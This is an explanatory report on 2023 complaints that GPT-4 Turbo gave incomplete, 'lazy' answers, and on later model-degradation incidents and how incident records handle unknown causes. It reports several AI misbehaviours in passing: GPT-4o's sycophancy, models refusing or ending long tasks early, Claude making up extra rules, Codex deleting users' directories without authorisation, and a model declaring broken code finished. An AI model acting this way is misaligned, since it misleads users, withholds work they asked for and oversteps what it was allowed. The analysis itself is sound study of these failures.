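A fix helps identify the cause of a problem when it reverses one known change and leaves everything else alone. If OpenAI had restored the October system prompt in ChatGPT for a random half of its users, and only those users had started getting complete answers, the prompt would have been the likely cause. The January snapshot couldn't isolate a cause this way, because OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed and the snapshot included at least one unrelated fix.

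Mixed results are even less useful for identifying the cause, because they leave unclear what effect needs explaining. The January model may have been less lazy in general but worse at diffs, or lazier in general but better at SEARCH/REPLACE. Or the fix may have worked on the conversational requests that OpenAI presumably tested but not on Aider's. Every cause proposed in December is compatible with all three possibilities.

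### Requested length and delivered length

Aider's benchmark covers one kind of Python task. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly whether models write as much as a user asks for. It combined each of 360 tasks in English and Chinese, from answering questions to writing stories, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, each set as an exact target, a maximum or a minimum. The 26 models tested on these 10,800 requests did not include GPT-4 Turbo.

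For requests with an exact length, they first calculated the deviation, LD, as a fraction of the requested length, and then turned it into a score:

too short: score = 100 × e^(5 × LD)

too long: score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD)

An answer half the requested length has an LD of −0.5 and scores about 8, while one that is 50% too long scores about 37. The researchers penalised short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text. Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 75.4.

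The "at least" requests most resemble the complaints of 2023, since any shortfall means the user got less than they asked for. These are the results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after GPT-4 Turbo. The last column is approximate because it was calculated for this report from the average shortfalls.

| Words requested, at least | Average shortfall | Approximate words written |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3% | 990 |
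| 2,048 | 32% | 1,390 |
| 4,096 | 65% | 1,430 |
| 8,192 | 83% | 1,390 |

GPT-4o seems to have stopped at about 1,400 words whether the user asked for 2,000 words or 8,000. LIFEBENCH found that this was well short of the model's output limit. It looks like a habitual length acquired in training. One forum user suspected something similar of GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but put the length at about 850 tokens. LIFEBENCH doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo had such a habit, but it makes the idea more plausible.

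Zhang and colleagues distinguished models that can't write long texts from models that use what they called lazy strategies, such as refusing or ending early. These strategies became much more common above 4,096 words and appeared on average in more than 10% of answers at 8,192 words. From experiments on a base model, which has not yet gone through post-training, they concluded that such refusals come partly from the first stage of training. The finding concerns a different model, but if it also holds for GPT-4 Turbo, a cause in the weights didn't necessarily come from post-training.

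Another explanation for some of the shortfall is that models are bad at counting words. In LIFEBENCH, models told to report the length of their own answers tended to overestimate long ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested length even when its answer was much shorter. An answer that falls short because the model miscounted isn't lazy in the sense used for GPT-4 Turbo. The CSV and refactoring tasks didn't depend on counting, because the user's own data or code determined how much there was to write. LIFEBENCH is therefore a large and careful measure of length, but not a substitute for a measure of completeness.

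### Requests with several parts

In December 2025, Ma and Liu tried to measure laziness more directly in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model three prompts: a question about quantum mechanics with five required topics, a request for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a request for a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o covered three of the topics, listed five challenges and wrote 326 words of the essay. The DeepSeek model wrote only 130.

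They then added an instruction to be as detailed and lengthy as possible. GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, so both models could clearly have written more the first time. Most benchmarks never test this part of the definition of laziness. The list of challenges, however, shrank from 299 words to 269.

The study is far too small for its conclusion that laziness is "pervasive". Its table has five rows, each apparently based on a single answer in each condition, and leaves out DeepSeek's list of challenges. In the second condition, Ma and Liu added the instruction but also raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to about 0.7. The instruction is the more likely reason for the longer essays, but they could have confirmed this by changing one thing at a time. They suggest that training on human ratings has biased models toward short answers, but their experiment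 doesn't test this.

They also cite Harada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once only about 15% of the time. This is partly because small chances of failure compound. If a model has a 90% chance of following each instruction, and the chances are independent, it follows all ten only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. An incomplete answer may therefore result from many small chances to fail rather than from a preference for doing less.

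The pattern of omissions helps to tell these apart. If a model had a 99% chance of writing each row of the 60-row table, it would produce the whole table about 55% of the time, and the failures would usually lack one or two rows scattered through the file. The Reddit user in November 2023 got the first row and an invitation to fill in the rest, which independent slips would almost never produce.

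### Refactoring benchmarks in 2026

The 89 tasks are no longer very hard for the best models. On the Aider leaderboard, last updated in April 2025, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1% of them using the older edit format, with which GPT-4 Turbo had performed poorly. Newer benchmarks use real projects, and most of the models they test work as agents, which can open files, edit them and run programs over many steps.

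In *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) assembled 1,099 Java refactorings and tested nine models. According to *CODETASTE* (2026), another refactoring study, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex already gets 75% of the SWE-Refactor tasks right. That figure can't be compared with Aider's, because the tasks and the language are different, and a model can fail on SWE-Refactor without leaving out any code.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* is smaller but closer to the original complaint. Its 170 tasks, in seven programming languages, come from real changes that affected many files. The task descriptions were rewritten and the tests reviewed by hand, so that an agent should not fail because of a vague request or an unfairly narrow test. Running the code against tests is a stricter check than counting nodes.

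Vaughan (2026) reports in the blog post *SWE-Bench ProMax* that agents often find and make the main change, then stop before the job is complete. For example, an agent might rename a function correctly but leave the old name in other files that call it. The user again gets only part of the work, but no placeholder comment marks what is missing, so Aider's count of lazy comments would miss the problem. It is also less clear that the agent could have done the rest, because finding every affected file in a large project is harder than copying out one method.

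## 2024 to 2026: later complaints for which developers did or did not find a cause

OpenAI never published a cause for the laziness of 2023, but developers have explained several later complaints. The best documented ones concern OpenAI's GPT-4o and coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude and coding agent Claude Code. Each delay in the table starts at either the release that users complained about or the first fault the developer later found.

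| Complaints | First statement | Published cause | Main evidence | Did the first statement hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2024 | No changes to the model or serving system | None | An internal check | No outsider could test it |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Initial details and a rollback | Combined training changes, after 7 days | User feedback, review of the tests | Yes, but it was thin |
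| Claude, August 2025 | A fault affecting two models, already rolled back for one | Three serving faults, after 43 days | User reports, reproduction of a fault | Only for part of the trouble |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | A plan for an investigation | Several small faults and no large one, after 46 days | Tests by version and hardware, traced feedback | It made no claim about the cause |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | A lower default setting | Three product changes, after 50 days | Feedback, removal of prompt lines | True but incomplete |

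### A training change that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from feedback that something was wrong. Its staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

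The update combined several changes to post-training. During post-training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

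OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". There is strong evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, because the behaviour began with it and the previous version was more balanced. But OpenAI was right to hedge about the individual changes, because restoring the old version undoes them all at once and can't show which of them mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare models trained with some of the changes and not others, and it reported no such comparison. Testing every combination of the three kinds of change it named (feedback, memory and fresher data) would take eight models, and it mentioned other changes too.

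OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so this doesn't show that the problem came from combining the changes. One of them could have caused most of the sycophancy alone without anyone noticing. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likewise concluded that memory was not definitely the cause.

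OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI had described something close to this in general terms in December 2023, when it wrote that training runs are unpredictable and that some faults are hard to detect. This documented case makes a similar account of the laziness more credible. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within two days, while complaints about laziness gathered about three weeks after the release of GPT-4 Turbo. That may be because flattery can appear in any conversation, while laziness mostly affected long, tedious tasks.

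OpenAI explained an odder habit even faster. Vaughan (2026), in *The Goblin Incident*, reports that on 28 April 2026 a Google engineer noticed Codex putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. Two days later OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The company may have begun investigating before the engineer posted about it. The habit was also easier to investigate than the "laziness" of 2023, because a computer can search millions of answers for "goblin", whereas counting unfinished answers requires knowing what each one should have contained.

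### Anthropic's denials in 2024

Anthropic responded to complaints in 2024 much as OpenAI had in 2023, but its denials were more specific. In an April post that Willison quotes, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He added that the company hadn't changed the temperature and did not see "anywhere where drift could happen".

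Four months later a Reddit user complained that Claude had been "dumbed down" and now quickly forgot tasks and struggled with basic code. Many others agreed, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. Alex Albert, who worked with developers at Anthropic, replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues. He also said that the company had "made no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline", in a statement that Willison (2024) dates to 26 August.

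"Inference pipeline" roughly means the serving system, so Albert ruled out more than OpenAI, which had said only that it had not updated the model. He did not mention the web interface, which the Reddit user suspected was the cause. Anthropic had also started to publish its system prompts, so users could check those themselves.

There is no evidence that Albert was wrong. Some users who had complained in April later found that Claude was back to normal, but chance or a change in their own tasks could explain that. But his assurance was only as reliable as Anthropic's ability to notice a fault, which the company found a year later to be limited.

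### How the same weights gave worse answers

In early August 2025, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's first explanation covered only a few days of the trouble. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that new serving software had degraded some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours from 25 August, and that Opus 4 was also affected. On 9 September, Anthropic announced two more faults in a page of status updates, *Model output quality* (2025). It published its full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on 17 September. All three faults were in the serving system.

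The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by its engineers accidentally sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could have problems for a whole session while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

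The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the system sampled each token from the most likely candidates. Claude's TPU software did some probability calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, which could give different results for which token was most likely, so that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method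 returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

A fault of this kind could make an answer lazy. Suppose that a model has written the first row of a CSV file. The token that starts the second row has a probability of 90%, the token that starts a note telling the user to do the rest has 8%, and all other tokens together have 2%. If the serving system drops the likeliest token, the chance of the note becomes

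8 / (8 + 2) = 80%.

Long answers are also more likely to contain such an error. If it occurred at random in one token in 10,000, it would affect about 21% of answers with 2,400 tokens and only 1% of answers with 100. Most of these errors would do little damage, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic reported this finding and gave it as one reason its evaluations missed the faults.

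Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. But the third fault depended on batch size, and a serving system often groups more requests together when it is busy, so quality could have varied with demand without anyone intending it. In 2023 Mollick had suspected an overloaded system, and a bug like this is one way load could affect an answer's content as well as its speed.

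The postmortem doesn't account for everything. On 9 September Anthropic had said that a bug, apparently this third one, affected Sonnet 4. Eight days later it wrote that it had been unable to reproduce the bug on that model and only believed the bug could have affected it. For another model, Opus 3, the evidence was that users' reports were consistent with the bug.

These faults show that OpenAI's 2023 statement left many possible causes open. Throughout August 2025, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had not updated Claude's weights. By then it was running Claude on three kinds of hardware. Clinton's 2024 argument had the same gap, because identical files produce equally good answers only if every server handles them properly.

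None of this makes a serving fault the most likely cause in 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's lazy answers didn't have the stray characters that revealed the second fault, so the routing error is the better comparison. A temporary fault would not easily explain why Gauthier still found placeholders in the API in late December, or why OpenAI responded to the complaints with a new snapshot in January. But the routing error lasted a month before Anthropic fixed it, so persistence alone doesn't rule out a serving fault.

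### Changes in the product around the model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. This time Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in its products and found nothing wrong with the API, as it explained on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly less intelligent results. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, but users preferred the smarter setting, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

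The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn from then on. If Claude had planned to rename a function in five files and had edited two, the conversation might later contain those two edits but not the plan to change the other three. Anthropic linked the bug to complaints of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

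The third change, on 16 April, most resembles the laziness of 2023. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. ChatGPT's 2023 iPhone prompt had a similar instruction to write a sentence or two, with an exception for long outputs. Even with its exception, Anthropic's instruction lowered performance by 3% in one of the company's evaluations. This makes it more plausible that a request for brevity could have harmed ChatGPT's work too, but 3% is a small loss, and Anthropic did not say whether it came from unfinished tasks.

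Anthropic's early statements were accurate but incomplete. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, the company answered questions about the complaints by pointing to a 6 March post in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained how to change the effort setting. By then Anthropic had restored the old default and fixed the reasoning bug, but the article doesn't mention either change. The company may have answered Axios some days earlier, or it may have known more than it was ready to explain. Readers in December 2023 could not have distinguished between these possibilities in OpenAI's case either.

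Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some customers felt "gaslit" and continued to suspect that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but maintained that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is compatible with the lower default because the model itself didn't change, even though Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed and lower token use. OpenAI's 2023 denial also left open the possibility of a deliberate change outside the model.

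Outsiders had also gathered evidence, but it was hard to interpret. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. If she was right about the date, Anthropic's account is incomplete, because its first change came in March. Cherny argued that the interface had begun to show less of Claude's thinking without affecting how the model worked. If so, some of the apparent decline might have come from the change in display. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point gap between two different models is almost no evidence about whether Claude Code got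 worse in March.

In a more recent case, users who suspected deliberate interference were partly right. In June 2026 Anthropic secretly restricted how its model Fable 5 answered some questions about language-model research, to stop competitors from using it to build rival systems. It withdrew the restrictions two days later, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic admitted that the company had been wrong not to tell users, but denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage their work. He attributed other complaints to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic was working on a fix but gave no date. Arbus identified only part of the cause, because he described this behaviour without explaining why it began.

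### The Codex investigation that found no large fault

In autumn 2025, OpenAI came closest to reporting that it had looked for a cause and not found one. Complaints about Codex had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, although neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product figures immediately showed a decline. OpenAI announced an investigation on 24 October. A week later, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had not found "a conclusive large issue" that would explain a consistent decline.

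The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Performance also fell with each compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and starts again from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction. A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

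Some of the change came from users, who were connecting Codex to more external tools. The team recommended simpler setups and shorter conversations.

Tibo concluded that a combination of these things was responsible. The report contains no estimate of how large the decline was or how much of it each one explains, so the smaller problems might account for all of the complaints or very few. Some people may have been reacting to bad luck.

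The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, found that a security routine was deleting settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. On some computers, programs started by Codex then used much slower libraries. In the developer's test, a calculation that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.71. OpenAI released the first affected version on 1 October 2025. The developer reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

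This fault can't have caused the September complaints, and it slowed users' programs rather than making the model less capable. It still shows that "no large issue" meant none that the team's tests could detect. The team had compared every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, and the fault first appeared in 0.43. The comparison probably missed it because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. OpenAI also monitored delays in its own systems, but a slow calculation on a user's computer would not show up there.

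### How developers traced the causes

Investigators can use a dated list of changes to identify possible causes. In April 2025, GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared straight after an update, which made the update the one obvious candidate. Anthropic's engineers had more difficulty when complaints rose sharply on 29 August 2025, the day of a load-balancing change. The change looked so routine that they didn't immediately connect it to the complaints.

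A list of changes also doesn't show how a model's behaviour has changed. When OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in 2024, it told users only that people tended to prefer it. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to give more detail but lacked good methods for measuring and describing how the model's behaviour had changed.

Engineers can test a suspected cause by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time and reran its evaluations, a method called ablation. It had tested the 25-word limit for weeks before release without seeing any harm, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. The Codex team compared the exact tokens that different versions of its API software had sent to the model over several months. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools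 and concluded that they made no difference.

This approach becomes harder as the number of settings grows. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Sixty flags allow about 10^18 combinations, although only a tiny fraction would have been in use. OpenAI also had all its employees use the same setup as its customers. Anthropic planned to move more of its staff to the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated changes had made the reasoning bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queuing. The other, a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. *GPT-5.5 Lands, DeepSeek V4 Undercuts Everyone & Claude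 Code Ships a Post-Mortem* (rinti, 2026) quotes a post in which Cherny wrote that the investigation was probably the most complex of his time on the team and that there were "many confounders".

Tests on the live serving system can find faults that don't appear on a developer's test machines, but they work best when engineers separate the results by server. In the case of the routing error, if requests failed 50% of the time on the wrong servers and 5% of the time elsewhere, misrouting 0.8% of them would raise the overall failure rate only from 5% to 5.36%. Engineers would need about 59,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they tested the two kinds of server separately, they would need about a dozen answers from each. The Codex team similarly ran evaluations on each type of hardware. It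 also trained statistical models to look for links between whether users kept using Codex and details such as their program version, operating system and serving cluster.

Users' transcripts helped in most of these cases. In October 2025 OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic had less access because its privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback. In 2026 it said that users had made it possible to find the faults by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

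A screenshot of a lazy answer from 2023 doesn't identify the server, the full system prompt or, in ChatGPT's case, the exact version of the model. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, people who sign in to the Codex program through ChatGPT still can't see which model answered each message, although the API returns that information. Without it, a user can't tell a change in a model from a switch to another one.

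### The cases that developers don't publish

These five episodes suggest that a developer who looks hard enough usually finds something, but they may overstate how often. Developers choose which investigations to publish, and they have more reason to write about a fault they fixed than about a search that failed.

Published reports could make developers seem better at finding causes than they are. Suppose users complain on 100 occasions and developers find the cause of 40. If developers publish 90% of the solved cases and 5% of the unsolved ones, readers will see 36 explanations and three admissions of failure. Developers would then appear to solve 92% of cases instead of 40%. These publication rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

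Quick explanations of striking faults probably distort the picture further. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, reports that the head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 over the previous 48 hours, and announced a fix the next day. That July, some users of the newer GPT-5.6 found that Codex had deleted their files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, OpenAI traced this to the model's attempts to create a temporary folder, which sometimes led it to delete the user's home directory by mistake. A deleted directory is easier to investigate than a vague decline in quality because it is a definite event with a command to look for.

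Many complaints are vaguer. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user complained that the model had stopped following instructions and declared broken code finished, but admitted having no solid evidence. A user in another thread, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, wondered whether OpenAI was adjusting its models to save computing power and wrote, "I’m not sure we will ever know?"

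Some unexplained complaints surely have no hidden cause. Willison observed in August 2025 that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. But a complaint can also look unfounded because the developer's tests missed the fault. Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems in Claude Code, and if the company had stopped investigating then, those complaints would have looked unfounded.

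The Codex report is less affected by this selection, because OpenAI announced the investigation and its plan before it knew the result. Users were waiting for an answer, so publishing nothing would have been awkward. OpenAI had also told users in December 2023 that it was looking into the laziness, but it released a new model the next month without reporting what, if anything, it had found.

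## How incident records treat an unknown cause, and what OpenAI's statement adds to one

OpenAI never published a cause for the laziness, so anyone recording the episode in a database of AI failures has to decide what to put under "cause". If they leave the field blank, later readers can't tell whether OpenAI looked and found nothing or the person filling in the form forgot. If they enter the most popular guess, readers may take it for a finding. AI incident records only partly address this problem. Medical-device regulators have gone further, with separate codes for several reasons a cause may be unknown.

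### Known and potential causes in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of deployed AI systems that failed or did harm. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of such a failure. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reports with analytical findings, but AI had no equivalent. Pittaras and McGregor proposed a way for experts to infer likely causes from public reports.

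Their system, GMF, has three lists of tags. Goals describe what the AI system was for, such as translation. Methods describe the technology it uses, such as a transformer neural network. Failures are technical causes, such as "distributional bias", which roughly means the training data did not represent the cases the system would encounter.

The annotator starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses the methods in those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which methods this system probably used, then infers the failure causes in the same way. For each tag, the annotator links a passage from a report, explains the choice in a comment and marks the tag "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is less certain but still likely.

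For GPT-4 Turbo, an annotator could enter code generation as a known goal and a transformer as a known method, since the T in GPT stands for "transformer". The failure cause would be a matter of opinion. Someone who believed the winter-break hypothesis might enter distributional bias as a potential cause, and someone who suspected post-training would need another tag. GMF allows both tags on one incident, and the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor annotated averaged 3.78 failure causes each.

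The annotators marked 48.68% of all their tags as known, but this figure combines goals, methods and failure causes. Their averages imply about 49 goals, 100 methods and 155 failure causes, or 304 tags in total, of which 148 were known. If every goal was known, at most 99 of the 155 failure causes (64%) were. If nearly every method was known too, hardly any of the causes were. So even in a set that experts annotated, outsiders may have known very few of the causes.

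The distinction between known and potential causes is useful, but GMF has no tag for a cause that people looked for and did not find. If every candidate is too weak to count as potential, the annotator enters nothing, and the record looks like one for an incident that nobody has analysed. Reasoning from similar incidents can also spread mistakes. Suppose one annotator wrongly blames distributional bias for an unhelpful chatbot, and two later annotators follow that precedent when they label similar incidents. A fourth annotator would then find three cases that look independent but all depend on the same error.

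The linked passages make such errors easier to trace, but a passage is only as reliable as the article it comes from. An annotator could quote Dataconomy's mistaken sentence about the 11 November update in good faith and so document, with a source, an acknowledgement that OpenAI never made.

### When an unfinished answer counts as an incident

Pittaras and McGregor describe incidents as public articles and reports about harms and failures of AI systems in real use. The laziness fits that description, but most other definitions require actual or possible harm.

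In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count an event as an incident if it "did or could have caused harm to individuals, property, or the environment". A spreadsheet with only one row would rarely qualify. A program with a placeholder comment in place of a password check might, if someone put it into use without noticing.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines both an AI incident and an AI hazard in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) summarises an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Most lazy answers are neither, because the user only loses time. The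 program without a password check would be a hazard until someone broke in, and an incident afterwards.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) then set out 29 standard criteria for describing incidents. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists the framework as non-binding, and countries can adopt the criteria and adapt them to their own laws. The framework's stated aims are to help policymakers understand incidents in different contexts, identify high-risk systems, assess risks and evaluate the effects on people and the planet. Policymakers could do most of this without learning why a model's behaviour had changed.

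Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is binding but narrower. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medicine, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The laziness of 2023 would not have qualified, because it came before the law, affected a general-purpose chatbot and did no known harm of this kind.

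The Article 73 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered companies a draft form in September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026 as well. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 binds only the providers of those systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

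Article 73's references to causes mainly concern whether the AI system caused the incident, rather than why the system behaved as it did. A provider must report once it has established that its AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Suppose a clinic asks a model for every drug that interacts with a patient's medicine. The model lists four of nine, the clinic assumes the list is complete, and the patient is seriously harmed. The provider could show that the short list led to the harm without knowing why the model stopped at four.

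The law also requires the provider to investigate. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule in 2023 might have led OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's November configuration, including its system prompt, tools and serving software, for an investigator. A fault in ChatGPT also reaches many countries at once, so several authorities could each receive a few of the reports. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when such a case needs international coordination.

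Reporting rules that depend on harm make sense because no authority could usefully examine every lazy answer if ChatGPT produced about two million a week, as the earlier estimate suggested. But these rules also mean that a model can become less reliable for millions of people without anyone having to record it. The first official report may come only after an unfinished answer has hurt someone, when the evidence about the original change is months old.

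### How medical-device reports handle an unknown cause

When a medical device may have contributed to an injury, the manufacturer reports the event using standard codes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) explains how to choose them. The codes fall into seven groups, and every report should have at least one code from each. The US regulator, the FDA, uses the same seven groups. According to MedTech Europe's *International nomenclature implementation in European incident reporting with medical devices*, the codes for device problems and for investigations have been mandatory on the European manufacturers' form since 1 January 2020.

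One group of codes describes the problem people observed, and the guidance asks for facts rather than speculation. Three others record what the manufacturer did to investigate (B codes), what it found (C codes) and what it concluded about the root cause (D codes). Because these are separate, a manufacturer can report that it tested a device thoroughly, found a defect and still could not explain the event.

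There are also several ways to record that something is missing. The definitions below draw partly on the FDA's wording, which CISMeF, a catalogue of medical terms at Rouen University Hospital, reproduces in *Cause Not Established*, *Conclusion not Yet Available* and *Insufficient Information Available*.

| Code | When a manufacturer uses it |
|---|---|
| Conclusion Not Yet Available (D16) | The investigation is still going on; not allowed in a final report |
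| Cause Not Established (D15) | The findings don't lead to a clear conclusion |
| Cause Linked to Device but Unable to Trace More Specifically (D1501) | The device was responsible, but nobody can locate the fault more exactly |
| Appropriate Term/Code Not Available (D17) | No standard conclusion matches |
| Insufficient Information (B22) | Essential facts, such as the manufacturer or the device, are missing and no further investigation is possible |

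These codes let a manufacturer complete the form properly while knowing only the name of the device. IMDRF points out that using them is better than leaving a field blank, because a blank might mean only that someone overlooked the field.

"Cause Not Established" implies that an investigation has taken place, but the guidance sets no minimum for one, and the investigations in its examples vary widely in extent. In one example, surgeons replaced an implanted defibrillator that had picked up electrical noise. The manufacturer confirmed the noise from the device's data, then tested its sensing, pacing, high-voltage output and other functions. All the results were normal, so the manufacturer ruled out a device fault but could not establish the cause.

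In another example, air passed a sensor in a dialysis line without setting off the alarm. The manufacturer received neither the device nor its logs, and the serial number was unreadable. It checked whether similar complaints were increasing, found that they were not, and ended its investigation. The conclusion is again "Cause Not Established", but the other codes distinguish the two cases. The defibrillator's B codes include "Testing of Actual/Suspected Device" and its C code is "Device Problem Excluded", while the dialysis equipment's B codes include "Device Not Returned" and its C code is "No Findings Available".

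The guidance also warns against blaming any fault an investigation happens to find. A woman reported that her powered wheelchair had moved into a road by itself. A technician found that its brakes were overdue for maintenance, but found nothing that would make it start moving. IMDRF leaves the brakes out of the codes because they did not bear directly on the cause. It would be a similar mistake to blame GPT-4 Turbo's laziness on the bug OpenAI fixed in its January 2024 snapshot, which affected text in languages other than English and doesn't explain why someone would get one row of a CSV file.

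Some of IMDRF's own examples code an uncertain cause as if it were known. When a catheter broke in a patient's eye, the "most likely" cause was another surgical instrument, and the recommended code is "Cause Traced to Another Device". The root cause of a broken bone plate could not be determined, according to the report, yet the code is "Cause Traced to Component Failure". A regulator who counted only the codes would treat both causes as known. GMF handles this better because an annotator could mark both causes as potential.

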